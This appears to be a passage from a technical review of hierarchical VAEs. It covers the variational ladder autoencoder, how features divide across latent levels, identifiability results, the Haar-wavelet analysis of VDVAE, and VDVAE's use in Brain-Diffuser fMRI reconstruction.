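Swapping and resampling can reveal what a trained model's levels control, but not whether training required those levels to learn features. *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017), which appeared three years before NVAE and VDVAE, argued that training does not require this of stacked levels. It also proposed an alternative, the variational ladder autoencoder, whose levels differ only in how much network lies between them and the image.

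### Why the bottom level can be enough

Zhao and colleagues begin with hierarchies in which each group depends only on the group directly above it, and the image depends only on the lowest group. They number the groups from the bottom, so z₁ is the one next to the image. Averaged over the data, the training bound equals

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x))\big]\;-\;\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\|\,p(x))\;-\;H(p_{\text{data}})$$

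The last term is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. Neither KL term can be negative, so the bound reaches its maximum only when both are zero. At that point the model generates images with the same frequencies as the data, and the encoder's posterior equals the one the generator implies.

It follows that the decoder's distribution for a given z₁ matches the distribution of real images that the encoder maps to that z₁. The two networks can then generate images by Gibbs sampling, which draws two variables in turn, each given the latest value of the other:

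$$z_1^{(t)}\sim q(z_1|x^{(t)}),\qquad x^{(t+1)}\sim p(x|z_1^{(t)})$$

In the long run these images follow the data distribution, although the chain never uses z₂ or any higher level. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a three-level VAE trained on MNIST. The chain's digits looked about as good as those the full model generated from the top down.

The proof needs three assumptions. Training must reach the global maximum, which requires networks flexible enough to fit the data and the posterior exactly. The chain must be ergodic, meaning roughly that it can reach any image from any other. The upper groups must affect the image only through z₁.

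NVAE and VDVAE don't meet the third assumption, because their generators add every group's sample to the running features that become the image. For models with such shortcuts, Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the chain avoids the learned prior but still draws every group from the encoder in each round. The same result holds for a VAE with a single group, so it doesn't show that the upper groups are redundant.

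Even in the simpler hierarchy, the upper groups can encode information when z₁ is enough. For example, z₂ could encode a digit's class while z₁ encodes the class, slant and stroke width. The chain would still work, and a classifier could read the class from z₂. The upper groups may also make it possible to reach the maximum. With z₁ alone and a fixed normal prior, the encoder's codes would have to fill out a normal distribution, whereas upper groups let the model learn a more complicated distribution for z₁. Training could therefore require the upper groups even if the finished model can do without them.

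### Child's reply

In an appendix to the VDVAE paper, Child responds that the last layer of an image model may have many thousands of variables, so Gibbs sampling from it could take unacceptably long to converge, while a hierarchy can generate an image efficiently. Child adds that training may not reach the global maximum in practice, and calls for further work to clarify the apparent contradiction between the two papers.

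A one-number "image" shows how slow the chain can be. Let x have a standard normal distribution, and let the encoder set z₁ to x plus noise with standard deviation s. Successive images have a correlation of 1/(1 + s²). The correlation with the starting image takes about 100 rounds to fall to 37% when s = 0.1, and about 10,000 rounds when s = 0.01. The chain therefore moves more slowly when the bottom group records the image more precisely. The lowest layer of VDVAE's face model has about a million variables.

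In an extreme case, such as Child's VAE that copies every pixel value into a latent variable and back, Gibbs sampling returns the starting image at every step, even though the model reaches the global maximum with a perfect prior. The chain isn't ergodic, so the proof doesn't apply. Everything the model has learned about images is in the prior, which the chain doesn't use.

Later results contradict Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that hierarchies offer little gain in representation efficiency or sample quality. As described earlier, extra dependent layers improved the likelihoods of Child's models without adding parameters, and with suitable upsampling the early layers all carried information. These models therefore use their upper levels, even though those levels may be unnecessary in principle.

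The narrower claim, that the objective doesn't require any particular level to learn features, still holds. Luhman and Luhman's models divided information between levels very differently but fitted the data equally well, and some of Child's networks left their upper layers empty. Even a level that is in use need not encode a concept, since an upper group could improve the likelihood by recording the average colour of each region.

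### Gaussian steps and multiple possibilities

The second argument is about the distributions used to build most stacked models. In a network trained to classify images, higher layers respond to increasingly abstract features and ignore irrelevant variation. If a VAE's encoder worked like this, its top group might encode an object's category and the group below its parts. To generate an image, the model would then have to map the category to a distribution over possible parts.

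At the global maximum, the encoder and the generator have the same form of this distribution. In most stacked models the generator's version is Gaussian, with a single peak, so the encoder's must be Gaussian too. But the parts of an object often come in distinct alternatives. In a picture of a face, for instance, the eyes may be bare or behind glasses, and few pictures fall in between. Zhao and colleagues argue that a hierarchy of Gaussian steps can't represent such alternatives well. Even when training doesn't reach the maximum, it pushes the encoder's distribution towards the generator's simple one.

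The Gaussian restriction applies to each step, so it limits a model with three groups much more than one with sixty. Suppose one group draws a number u from a Gaussian, and the network sets the mean of the next group to 1 if u is positive and to −1 otherwise. Given only the groups above u, the next group's distribution has two peaks, even though every step is Gaussian. Child kept Gaussian layers in VDVAE on the hypothesis that depth matters more than the form of each distribution.

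Zhao and colleagues also tested a three-level Gaussian stack on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They resampled the noise at one level and held it fixed at the other two. Almost all the variation came from the top level, and the lower two made only very minor changes.

This result does not contradict the proof that the bottom level is enough, because the proof concerns the raw values of z₁, while the experiment resampled only its standardised offsets. The experiment does show a stack failing to spread features over its levels, but the model was very small and the result was judged by eye.

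### A hierarchy made from network depth

In the variational ladder autoencoder, the groups don't depend on one another in the prior. Each is a plain vector of independent standard normal variables, and the hierarchy lies in the decoder:

$$\tilde z_L=f_L(z_L),\qquad \tilde z_l=f_l(\tilde z_{l+1},z_l),\qquad x\sim r(x;f_0(\tilde z_1))$$

Each f is a neural network, and r is a Gaussian distribution over pixel values. The top group passes through every network on its way to the image, and the bottom group passes through only the last two. The encoder computes the bottom group from shallow features and the top group from deep ones. Training uses the ordinary VAE bound. The ladder VAE of 2016, despite its similar name, uses a standard stack as its generator.

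Zhao and colleagues assume that more abstract features need a more expressive network, and use depth as a rough measure of expressiveness. A shallow group of latent variables can encode stroke width but not digit identity. If the deep group used its few variables for stroke width, no other group could encode digit identity, and reconstruction would get worse. Training should therefore move simple features into the shallow groups.

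To see what each level controlled, the researchers varied it while fixing or randomly sampling the others. The MNIST model has three levels, and the other two models have four each.

| Level | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Digit identity, mostly | General structure | Pose and general structure |
| Second from top | – | Digit identity | Face identity |
| Second from bottom | Digit width and tilt | Variations in a digit's shape | Skin and hair colour |
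| Bottom | Stroke width | Colour scheme | Ambient colour |

This division is much clearer than the one in the three-level stack, though the evidence is again pictures, with no classifier or score. The levels are still not fully separate. On MNIST, setting the middle level to "wide" produces more zeros than ones. The top level is independent of the middle one, so the digit's identity must depend on both.

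### Abstraction, extent or complexity

In NVAE and VDVAE's face models, the top groups have both the coarsest grids and the most layers below them, so either could explain the order of the features. The ladder autoencoder helps separate these causes. Zhao and colleagues flatten the features before each connection to the latent variables, so no group has a grid and even the bottom one can affect the whole picture.

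The features are not ordered by spatial extent. Ambient colour is at the bottom even though it covers the entire photograph, and stroke width affects every part of a digit. Abstraction fits the order better, but it is hard to see why pose should be more abstract than identity.

*Structure by Architecture* (Leeb, Lanzillotta et al., 2020) suggests a more precise criterion, how nonlinear the mapping from a latent variable to the pixels is. Changing the ambient colour is close to adding the same amount to every pixel. Turning a head moves the edges of the nose, eyes and hair to new pixels, which no simple addition can do. The paper's autoencoder, which has no KL term, feeds 12 latent variables into the decoder at 12 different depths. When trained on 3DShapes, a set of computer-generated images of an object in a room, it encoded shape and orientation in the deepest variables and colour in the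 shallowest, as the criterion predicts.

Two other ladder models reverse this order. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (Li, Murkute and colleagues, 2020) trains the deepest level first, then adds the shallower ones in turn. *Multi-Facet Clustering Variational Autoencoders* follows a similar schedule, with two levels and a prior made of clusters.

| Work | Training | Dataset | Deeper levels | Shallower levels |
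|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | All levels together | SVHN | Structure, digit identity | Digit shape, colour |
| Leeb and colleagues | All levels together | 3DShapes | Shape, orientation | Colour |
| Li and colleagues | Deepest first | 3DShapes | Colour | Size, orientation, shape |
| *Multi-Facet Clustering* | Deepest first | SVHN | Background colour | Digit identity |
| *Multi-Facet Clustering* | Deepest first | 3DShapes | Floor or wall colour | Shape |

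The evidence for the reversals is quantitative as well as visual. In *Multi-Facet Clustering*, a classifier identified SVHN digits with 69.5% accuracy from the shallow level and 22.3% from the deep one. On 3DShapes, Li and colleagues measured 6.94 nats of information in the deepest level, 6.07 in the middle one and none in the shallowest. The deepest level's figure is close to the information in the dataset's three colours, which have ten possible values each and so contain ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. The middle level's is close to that in the eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen orientations, which together contain ln 480, or 6.17 nats.

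They also observed features changing levels during training. The deepest level at first contained 10.59 nats, with colour, shape and orientation mixed together. Once the second level became available, shape and orientation moved there, and the deepest level fell to 6.94 nats.

These reversals probably happen because a shallow group can't encode a complicated feature, but a deep network can still compute a simple one. A small group that trains first will tend to encode whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, and in a picture of a room that is the colour of the walls and floor. *Multi-Facet Clustering* reports that the levels separated well only when the number of variables in the style or colour level was within a narrow range. Training all the levels together doesn't guarantee a clean order either. When Li and colleagues trained the original ladder on 3DShapes, colour was split across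 levels, which held 4.41, 4.69 and 5.01 nats from deepest to shallowest.

The best evidence that levels can separate features without any spatial scale comes from *Multi-Facet Clustering*'s MNIST model, which has no convolutions or grids. A classifier identified the digit with 94.95% accuracy from the deeper level and 17.34% from the shallower one. The deeper level also trained first, so depth may not fully explain the difference.

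NVAE's CIFAR-10 model allows a similar test because its groups all share one grid size. If its upper groups still control the overall layout when resampled one at a time, latent grid size can't be the reason. Sampling order and depth would remain possible causes.

### When data can determine the levels

Later theoretical work studies when the data would determine a hierarchy's contents, instead of leaving several equally good solutions. Latent variables are identifiable if any two models that meet certain conditions and fit the data perfectly must agree on them, up to some limited kind of relabelling.

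*Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a broad class of hierarchies. The proof requires each latent variable to have at least two "pure children", variables with no other parent. No variable may influence another that shares a parent with it, and the observed data must contain enough information to recover every latent variable and every source of noise. Under these and some further technical conditions, the data determine both the connections and the latent variables.

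The proof works upward from the data. Whatever one observed variable shares with all the others must come from its latent parents, so a model that separates shared from unshared information can recover those parents. The method then treats them as observed and repeats the step. Kong and colleagues tested it on four views of each MNIST digit, made by cropping the image twice and rotating each crop twice. The method correctly paired the views that came from the same crop.

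NVAE and VDVAE violate these conditions. Each of their groups influences all the groups below it, so the first group influences the second and third, and the second also influences the third. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) excludes such triangles even for linear hierarchies. NVAE's face model also has far more latent variables than pixel values, so no smooth function of the image can recover them all. Its levels might still be stable across training runs, but this theory doesn't guarantee it.

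The 2023 result also allows mixing within a variable. If a latent variable consists of two numbers, one for glasses and one for beard, each recovered number may depend on both features. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) rule this out under stronger conditions in *Beyond the Black Box*. In their model, higher-level concepts are effects of lower-level ones, as when wheels and a frame in the right arrangement make a bicycle. Each lower-level concept needs a distinctive pattern of connections to the higher-level ones, and text that accompanies the images helps identify the top level. The data must also vary enough, because if knights and horses always appear together, the model can only learn them as one concept.

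Other results rely on different structure. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) uses 2L + 1 adjacent observations in time to identify the latent variables of an L-layer hierarchy jointly, then uses sparse connections to separate them within layers. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that discrete concepts in text are identifiable at every level, up to a relabelling of their values. This reliance on structure fits the broader finding that disentangling factors without labels needs extra assumptions. NVAE and VDVAE lack this structure, since they train on single images without captions and their latent variables are continuous and densely connected.

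Even with such a theory, an experiment can measure a feature's size instead of its abstraction. In the 2025 paper, Kong and colleagues looked for concepts in Stable Diffusion, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activity using a few active features at a time, at three stages of this process. The strongest feature affected 53% of the picture at the noisiest stage, 30% at the middle stage and 27% at the least noisy stage. Switching it off also changed the image most at the noisiest stage.

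Kong and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of abstraction, but the percentages measure only spatial extent. One of their examples has a feature for a cat's whole face at the noisiest stage and one for its eyes at the least noisy. These features differ in size at least as clearly as in abstraction. A colour cast over the whole picture would be a better test because it is large but not abstract.

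## Average pooling and wavelets: the case that levels are spatial scales

The variational ladder autoencoder separates features by network depth, without grids. In VDVAE, depth and grid size change together. Its encoder moves from each grid to a coarser one by average pooling, which replaces each block of neighbouring cells with their mean. *A Multi-Resolution Framework for U-Nets with Applications to Hierarchical VAEs* (Falck, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that average pooling has an exact counterpart in wavelet analysis, which splits a signal into patterns of different sizes. This result is the most direct mathematical argument that levels encode spatial scales.

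Their framework covers U-Nets, networks that shrink an image in steps and then enlarge it again, usually with skip connections that pass features from the shrinking half to the enlarging half at each grid size. VDVAE's encoder and generator together form a U-Net.

### Four pixels as averages and details

*Wavelets for Computer Graphics* (Stollnitz, DeRose and Salesin, 1995) introduces the simplest wavelets, the Haar wavelets, with a row of four pixels whose values are 9, 7, 3 and 5. The averages of the two pairs are 8 and 4. Recovering the pixels also requires a detail coefficient for each pair, which is added to the average to give the first pixel and subtracted from it to give the second. The coefficients are 1 for the left pair and −1 for the right. Averaging 8 and 4 gives 6, with a detail coefficient of 2.

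| Cells in the row | Averages | Details lost in reaching them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9, 7, 3, 5 | – |
| 2 | 8, 4 | 1, −1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |

The numbers 6, 2, 1 and −1, ordered from coarse to fine, contain the same information as the four pixels. In a two-dimensional picture, each 2×2 block has one average and three detail coefficients.

Average pooling keeps the averages and drops the details. VDVAE's generator fills the larger grid by copying each cell, which amounts to setting the missing details to zero. Copying 8 and 4 gives 8, 8, 4, 4, and the groups on the larger grid would have to add 1, −1, −1 and 1 to restore the original row of 9, 7, 3, 5.

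Averages and details are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add. The mean square of the four pixels is 41, with 40 from the pair averages and 1 from the finest details. If a network pooled this row once and copied each average back to its two pixels, its mean squared error would be 1.

### What the two theorems prove

Let $V_j$ be the set of images on a grid with $2^j$ cells along each side, and let $U_{j-1}$ contain the details that separate $V_j$ from the coarser $V_{j-1}$. Let $\pi_j$ convert pixel values into Haar coefficients. Theorem 2 of Falck and colleagues is then

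$$\pi_{j-1}(\mathrm{pool}(x))=\mathrm{proj}_{V_{j-1}}(\pi_j(x))$$

Pooling an image and then computing its Haar coefficients gives the same result as computing the coefficients first and deleting the finest ones. *A Unified Framework for U-Net Design and Analysis* (2023) illustrates this with another row of four pixels.

Theorem 3 concerns a network that pools between its layers and has no skip connections. It assumes that, if there were no pooling, the decoder could exactly undo the encoder at every grid size. In slightly simplified notation,

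$$\sum_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{proj}_{U_{j-1}}X_j\|^2}{\mathrm{Lip}(F_j)^2}\;\le\;\mathcal{W}_2(\text{reconstructions},\,\text{data})^2$$

Here $X_j$ is the features that reach the pooling step on grid j, and each numerator measures what pooling discards from them. $F_j$ is the encoder up to that step, and its Lipschitz constant, Lip, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two images. Dividing by Lip prevents the encoder from making the discarded part look small by shrinking all its features. The distance on the right is the smallest root-mean-square difference achievable by pairing reconstructions with images. Its square cannot exceed the mean squared reconstruction error, which pairs each image with its own reconstruction.

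Low reconstruction error therefore requires the encoder to leave little in the part that pooling discards. If the encoder passes on the row 9, 7, 3, 5 unchanged and the network pools once, both sides of the inequality equal 1. To reduce the error, the encoder has to change the features before pooling.

Falck and colleagues conclude that U-Nets with average pooling implicitly learn a Haar wavelet representation of the data. They extend this to hierarchical VAEs by treating the prior and the posterior as two U-Nets. Only the posterior has skip connections from the encoder, and the KL terms penalize differences between the two. Each larger grid then adds the details that the smaller grids could not represent.

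The proof doesn't cover NVAE, which changes grid size with strided convolutions. These learn how to combine neighbouring cells and need not average them.

### A coarse grid of features is not a blurred image

VDVAE's encoder processes the photograph before each pooling step, and Theorem 3 restricts only the features the encoder produces. These theorems therefore don't show that the top groups encode a blurred copy of the photograph and the lower groups sharpen it.

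Consider a dataset of two-pixel images whose average is always 8, such as (9, 7), (10, 6) and (7, 9). Pooling the pixels always gives 8, which loses everything that distinguishes the images. Suppose the encoder instead outputs the pair (d + m, d − m), where d is the detail coefficient and m is the amount by which the average differs from 8. The three images become (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1). Pooling now gives 1, 2 and −1, and the decoder can recover every image by adding the pooled number to 8 for the left pixel and subtracting it from 8 for the right. The part that pooling discards is zero, as Theorem 3 requires for perfect reconstruction, yet the coarse grid holds the finest detail of the original images. Minimising reconstruction error favours this encoder over one that passes on the average.

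Real encoders also have many channels, unlike the idealised U-Net. In the CIFAR-10 model of Falck and colleagues, the generator's running features have 384 channels. If the encoder is equally wide, its 4×4 grid holds 6,144 numbers, twice the image's 3,072 pixel values, so pooling down to that grid need not lose any information.

A coarse grid can hold meaningful features for the same reason. If a channel responds strongly to spectacle frames, its average over a 32×32-pixel cell still indicates that there are glasses in that part of the picture, even though blurring the photograph would erase the thin frames. Many image classifiers average their last features over the whole picture before predicting what it shows, so features can stay meaningful even when pooled into a single cell.

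Some evidence suggests that hierarchical VAEs use this freedom. Shu and Ermon's error scores, described earlier, suggest that VDVAE's top groups are not simply an efficient blurred copy of the image. *Relaxed-Responsibility Hierarchical Discrete VAEs* (2020) describes a five-layer model, trained on photographed house numbers, whose latent variables take values from a fixed list. When the experimenters resampled one layer at a time, layer 2 seemed to control which digit appeared. Classifiers also identified the digit more easily from layer 2 than from the latent variables of a one-layer model. These results support the idea that a level can hold a concept, but comparing layer 2 with the other four layers would have better tested whether digit identity is concentrated there.

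Pooling still gives the model a bias towards spatial scales. The average brightness of a region survives pooling without any learning, but the encoder has to learn a special feature to preserve a thin frame or the exact position of an eyelash. Such details are easier to encode on a larger grid, where the skip connections supply them directly. Falck and colleagues go further and write that the U-Net structure encourages each level to correspond to a different degree of abstraction. They say their analysis characterises this intuition, but their theorems concern only the sizes of patterns.

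### VDVAE as a process that gains resolution

Falck and colleagues also describe how VDVAE's generator moves through its levels. They treat it as an approximation to a diffusion process, in which a state changes continuously through drift and random noise:

$$dZ_t=\big(\mu_1(t,Z_t)+\mu_2(t,Z_t)\big)\,dt+\sigma(t,Z_t)\,dW_t$$

The state $Z_t$ is the running array of features, the two μ terms are the drift, and σ scales the noise $dW_t$. The forward Euler method approximates such a process in short steps, computing the drift and noise level at the start of each step and holding them fixed until the next. One VDVAE layer corresponds to a step in two halves. The first half adds a predicted shift and a random sample to the features, and the second adds a correction without randomness. At certain times the generator copies the features into a larger grid, and the process continues there.

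On this account, the number of groups at one grid size is partly a choice about accuracy, like the number of time steps in a weather simulation. If a model used twenty groups on the 16×16 grid instead of ten, each would probably do less, and the tenth would no longer have the same role. It is therefore doubtful that a single group is a natural unit to interpret, even if the groups at one grid size have a clear role together.

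The process also starts from a single point, because VDVAE's generator begins with an array of zeros. Falck and colleagues think this is why their models produced good digits and faces but unrecognisable pictures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, despite excellent likelihoods. They argue that faces resemble one another enough to be easy to reach from one starting point, and question whether faces are a suitable benchmark for these models. That doubt also applies to most of the evidence about levels, which comes from faces.

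The starting point probably doesn't explain everything. Luhman and Luhman roughly halved the Fréchet inception distance on CIFAR-10 by changing the output layer and the KL targets. Falck and colleagues also used different temperatures, 0.5 for the faces, 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for 32×32 ImageNet, though they chose them by eye to get the best images.

### One block for many layers

The drift and noise level in the equation depend on time, which corresponds to each layer having its own weights. Falck and colleagues suspected that separate weights were redundant, because the state itself could encode how far the process had got. They tested this by repeating the same network block at each grid size. Each repetition still samples its own group of latent variables.

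The results on handwritten digits from MNIST, in nats per image, are as follows. Lower is better.

| Layers per grid size | Separate weights | One repeated block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.87 | 86.87 |
| 2 | 84.44 | 85.25 |
| 3 | 82.64 | 84.92 |
| 4 | 82.46 | – |
| 5 | – | 83.92 |
| 10 | – | 82.67 |
| 20 | – | 81.84 |

Every model with a repeated block has 107,000 parameters, while the one with four separate blocks per grid size has 206,000. Repetition helps a great deal, but separate weights do better with the same number of layers. A repeated block must be applied about ten times to match three separate blocks.

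On CIFAR-10, repeating a block twenty times gave 3.54 bits per dimension on the test images, against 3.01 with four separate blocks. Training was unstable, though, and two separate blocks scored worse than one. The larger models give a clearer comparison:

| Dataset | Weights | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Separate | 43 | 39 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 268 | 25 | 2.88 |
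| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 105 | 39 | 2.83 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | Separate | 78 | 119 | 3.67 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | Shared | 169 | 55 | 3.68 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | Shared | 235 | 85 | 3.65 |
| CelebA, 64×64 | Separate | 75 | 125 | 2.02 |
| CelebA, 64×64 | Shared | 125 | 75 | 2.02 |

Sharing thus saves 36% to 54% of the parameters in these models with almost no loss. The larger number of latent variables doesn't explain the result. When Falck and colleagues raised that number from 396,000 to about 3.2 million in a CIFAR-10 model with 39 million parameters, the score stayed between 2.87 and 2.88.

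These experiments make it unlikely that every layer needs its own specialised network. They don't show that one network would work for every layer, because the large models still contain many different blocks. The ImageNet model with 55 million parameters has four blocks on the 16×16 grid and eleven on the 32×32 grid, and uses each ten times in a row. Its layers on the 1×1, 4×4 and 8×8 grids all keep separate weights, so the ImageNet result applies only to the 16×16 and 32×32 grids. The CIFAR-10 model with 25 million parameters repeats blocks on every grid, but it still has 22 different blocks.

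Layers with the same weights can also have different roles. Long division repeats one rule, but it produces the hundreds first, then the tens, then the units, because each step works on the remainder from the previous one. A repeated VDVAE block could likewise determine an object's outline on one pass and its shading on the next.

In VDVAE, such differences would have to come from the running features, because the encoder supplies the same image features to every layer on a given grid, including each repetition of a block. Falck and colleagues also tried giving each layer features from its own encoder layer. The scores hardly changed, at 2.85 against 2.86 on CIFAR-10 and 3.69 for both versions on ImageNet.

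### Whether the state records its own position

If repeated blocks behave differently at different depths, the running features must contain some information about depth. Falck and colleagues propose that the overall size of the features provides it. They passed ten batches of 100 images through trained models and measured the norm of the features (the square root of the sum of their squares) before every layer of the generator. On average, the norm grew from layer to layer within each grid size and jumped when the grid size changed.

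They then trained models that divided the features by their norm at every layer of the encoder and the generator, which removes this clue. The score worsened from 2.93 to 6.80 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and from 3.68 to 6.76 on ImageNet. On MNIST it worsened from 81.69 to 464.68 nats. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs broke down before training finished.

Falck and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models rely on a representation of time, but the damage is too severe to support so specific a conclusion. A 32×32 grid with 384 channels has 393,216 features, so if each image's features have a norm of 1, a typical value is about 0.0016. Each layer's contribution could then far outweigh everything the earlier layers had computed. Growth in the norm is not strong evidence either, because the norm tends to grow when a network keeps adding contributions to the same array, whether or not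 any layer uses the norm.

Two simple checks would be to rescale the features to a fixed but realistic size, or to keep the normalisation and give each layer its position as an extra input. If the extra input restored most of the lost performance, the likely cause would be the missing information about depth; otherwise, it would be the normalisation itself.

### Hierarchies with only one grid size

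Falck and colleagues also trained VDVAEs in which every layer works on a 32×32 grid, and compared them with models of about the same size that use five grids, from 1×1 to 32×32.

| Dataset | One grid size | Five grid sizes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (nats) | 81.40 | 80.14 |
| CIFAR-10 (bits per dimension) | 2.89 | 2.87 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 (bits per dimension) | 3.68 | 3.67 |

Falck and colleagues had expected a larger difference. If the coarse grids were essential for modelling an image's layout, removing them should arguably have hurt more. But layout accounts for few of an image's bits, so the gap of 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 61 bits per image, could include a good deal of structure. They suggest measuring sample quality as well.

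Falck and colleagues also tested whether Fourier features, which are sine and cosine transformations of a network's values, improve the models. These features help some diffusion models but did not help VDVAE, which they attribute to the Haar representation that pooling already imposes. However, the features also didn't help the models with one grid size, which have no pooling between grids to impose that representation, so the lack of benefit in VDVAE is weak evidence for the wavelet explanation.

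It is more useful to ask whether early groups in the single-grid models still determine layout and late groups texture. Like NVAE's CIFAR-10 model, mentioned earlier, these models hold grid size constant across groups. NVAE's ImageNet model is also single-grid, with 28 groups on a 16×16 grid. The code page *The Official PyTorch Implementation of "LSGM"* gives the commands for training another CIFAR-10 NVAE, with 20 groups at one scale.

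Nobody appears to have published an experiment on what the individual groups in any of these models encode. Serez and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the top third of an NVAE's groups was by far the most sensitive, but their measurements don't isolate the effect of individual groups, because the thirds appear to differ in grid size as well as in sampling order. *Pytorch implementation (using Distributed Data Parallel and Automatic Mixed Precision) of Nouveau-VAE*, a code page that seems to describe the same model, lists three scales with eight groups each.

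NVAE's CIFAR-10 model would be a good control because nearly all its groups can affect the whole picture. A value can spread about four grid positions per group, so it can cross the 16×16 grid within roughly four groups. Since the first 25 or so of the model's 30 groups have much the same reach, differences in reach couldn't explain an order among them.

An investigator could measure that order with Haar coefficients. They could resample one group while keeping the standardised offsets of all the others, subtract the old image from the new one, and calculate how much of the squared difference lies at each scale. Changing the row 9, 7, 3, 5 to 11, 9, 5, 7 would alter only the overall average, while changing it to 10, 6, 3, 5 would alter only the finest details.

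If the early groups changed mostly coarse coefficients and the late groups mostly fine ones, models would develop a coarse-to-fine order even without pooling between latent grids, and the theorems would explain less of VDVAE's behaviour than they seem to. If all the groups changed every scale to a similar extent, the grids would be the likely cause of the order in the larger models. To look for concepts, the investigator would also need to record how often each group changes the class that a separate classifier assigns to the picture, and compare groups whose changes have similar Haar coefficients.

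## Brain-Diffuser: VDVAE for layout, CLIP for meaning

Most of the evidence about VDVAE's levels comes from aligned faces. Brain-Diffuser, which uses brain activity to reconstruct the photographs people are looking at, provides evidence from much more varied pictures. Its first stage uses the upper levels of a trained VDVAE, but it needs a second model to produce recognisable objects, which suggests that those levels lack some of the information required.

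In *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The second stage of their method uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and captions into lists of numbers. The networks are trained so that an image and its own caption get similar lists.

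### Two stages

The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people looked at photographs of everyday scenes. Ozcelik and VanRullen used data from four participants, with 8,859 training photographs for each and 982 test photographs that all four saw.

For the first stage, Ozcelik and VanRullen used a 75-layer VDVAE trained on 64×64 ImageNet photographs. They ran each photograph from the fMRI training set through its encoder and kept the latent values from the first 31 layers, a total of 91,168 numbers. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict these numbers from the voxels. For a test photograph, the regression predicts the latent values of the first 31 layers from brain activity alone, the prior supplies those of the other 44, and the decoder produces a 64×64 picture. They stopped at 31 layers to limit the size of the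 regression and because further layers made little difference to the pictures.

These layers extend far down the hierarchy. With 16 latent variables per grid cell, the total of 91,168 matches 30 layers on grids up to 16×16 plus one layer on the 32×32 grid. Only about 10% of the variables come from grids of 8×8 or smaller, so the experiment tests the upper and middle levels together.

The second stage enlarges the picture to 512×512 and passes it to Versatile Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The model adds 37 of its 50 steps' worth of noise to a compressed version of the picture, then removes it using CLIP features as a guide. Separate ridge regressions predict the CLIP features of the photograph and of its captions from the same brain activity.

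### What each stage contributes

Ozcelik and VanRullen removed parts of the system in turn and scored the results for one participant. Pixel correlation and structural similarity (SSIM) measure low-level resemblance. The other two scores use features from Inception, an image classifier, and from CLIP. Each gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reconstruction's features are closer to those of the correct photograph than to those of another test photograph, so guessing would score 50%.

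| System | Pixel correlation | SSIM | Inception | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDVAE alone | 0.358 | 0.437 | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Full system | 0.305 | 0.367 | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| Without VDVAE | 0.143 | 0.302 | 87.3% | 92.6% |
| Without CLIP's image features | 0.327 | 0.433 | 84.7% | 84.5% |
| Without CLIP's caption features | 0.279 | 0.333 | 87.9% | 91.2% |

VDVAE alone produces vague silhouettes in roughly the right places. Without VDVAE, the system generates the right kind of scene but loses the objects' positions. In one example, VDVAE captures the arrangement of a street and its buildings, but the version without it does not.

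The nearly identical high-level scores with and without VDVAE show only that VDVAE adds no measurable meaning to what CLIP already supplies. VDVAE's upper levels may still encode what things are, since removing either set of features would change little if both indicated an aeroplane. The result is therefore weaker support than it seems for the scale reading, in which those levels encode where things are but not what they are.

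VDVAE alone also scores well above 50% on both high-level measures. A formula from Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, helps to interpret this. Suppose the test photographs fall into k equally common categories, and a reconstruction carries no information about differences within a category. If it wins a comparison between categories with probability q, its expected score is

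$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q$$

Perfectly separating two kinds of scene, such as indoor and outdoor, would therefore score 75%. VDVAE's 71.1% and 77.0% might come from little more than recognising a blue sky. The full system's 92.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because perfectly sorting scenes into seven categories would score 92.9%.

The CLIP score also favours any system that uses CLIP to generate its images. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that when a brain decoding system optimises an image to match decoded CLIP features, scoring the image with CLIP only confirms that the system is internally consistent. Inception is a fairer measure because Brain-Diffuser doesn't use it to generate images. On that measure, VDVAE alone scores 10.8 percentage points below the full system, about half the gap on the CLIP score.

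The CLIP features also affect layout, as well as meaning. Removing the caption features lowers the pixel correlation from 0.305 to 0.279. Ozcelik and VanRullen suggest that captions contain some information about layout, such as the number of objects. For a skiing scene with one person, the version without caption features generates two people.

### Missing from the latents, or lost on the way

VDVAE's weak high-level scores could also come from the regression, the low resolution, or the model's difficulty with varied scenes.

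The regression limits what VDVAE can show. Shirakawa and colleagues point out that a ridge regression's prediction is always a weighted sum of the training targets:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,y_i$$

Here each y is the latent vector of one training photograph, and the weights m depend on the new brain activity. With 8,859 training photographs, the predictions can vary in at most 8,859 directions, less than a tenth of the 91,168 dimensions. Each prediction also blends the raw latent values of many photographs. Luhman and Luhman found that direct blending failed in models with a hierarchical prior, and VDVAE has such a prior. Vague silhouettes might therefore appear even if each photograph's own latent values clearly encoded its objects.

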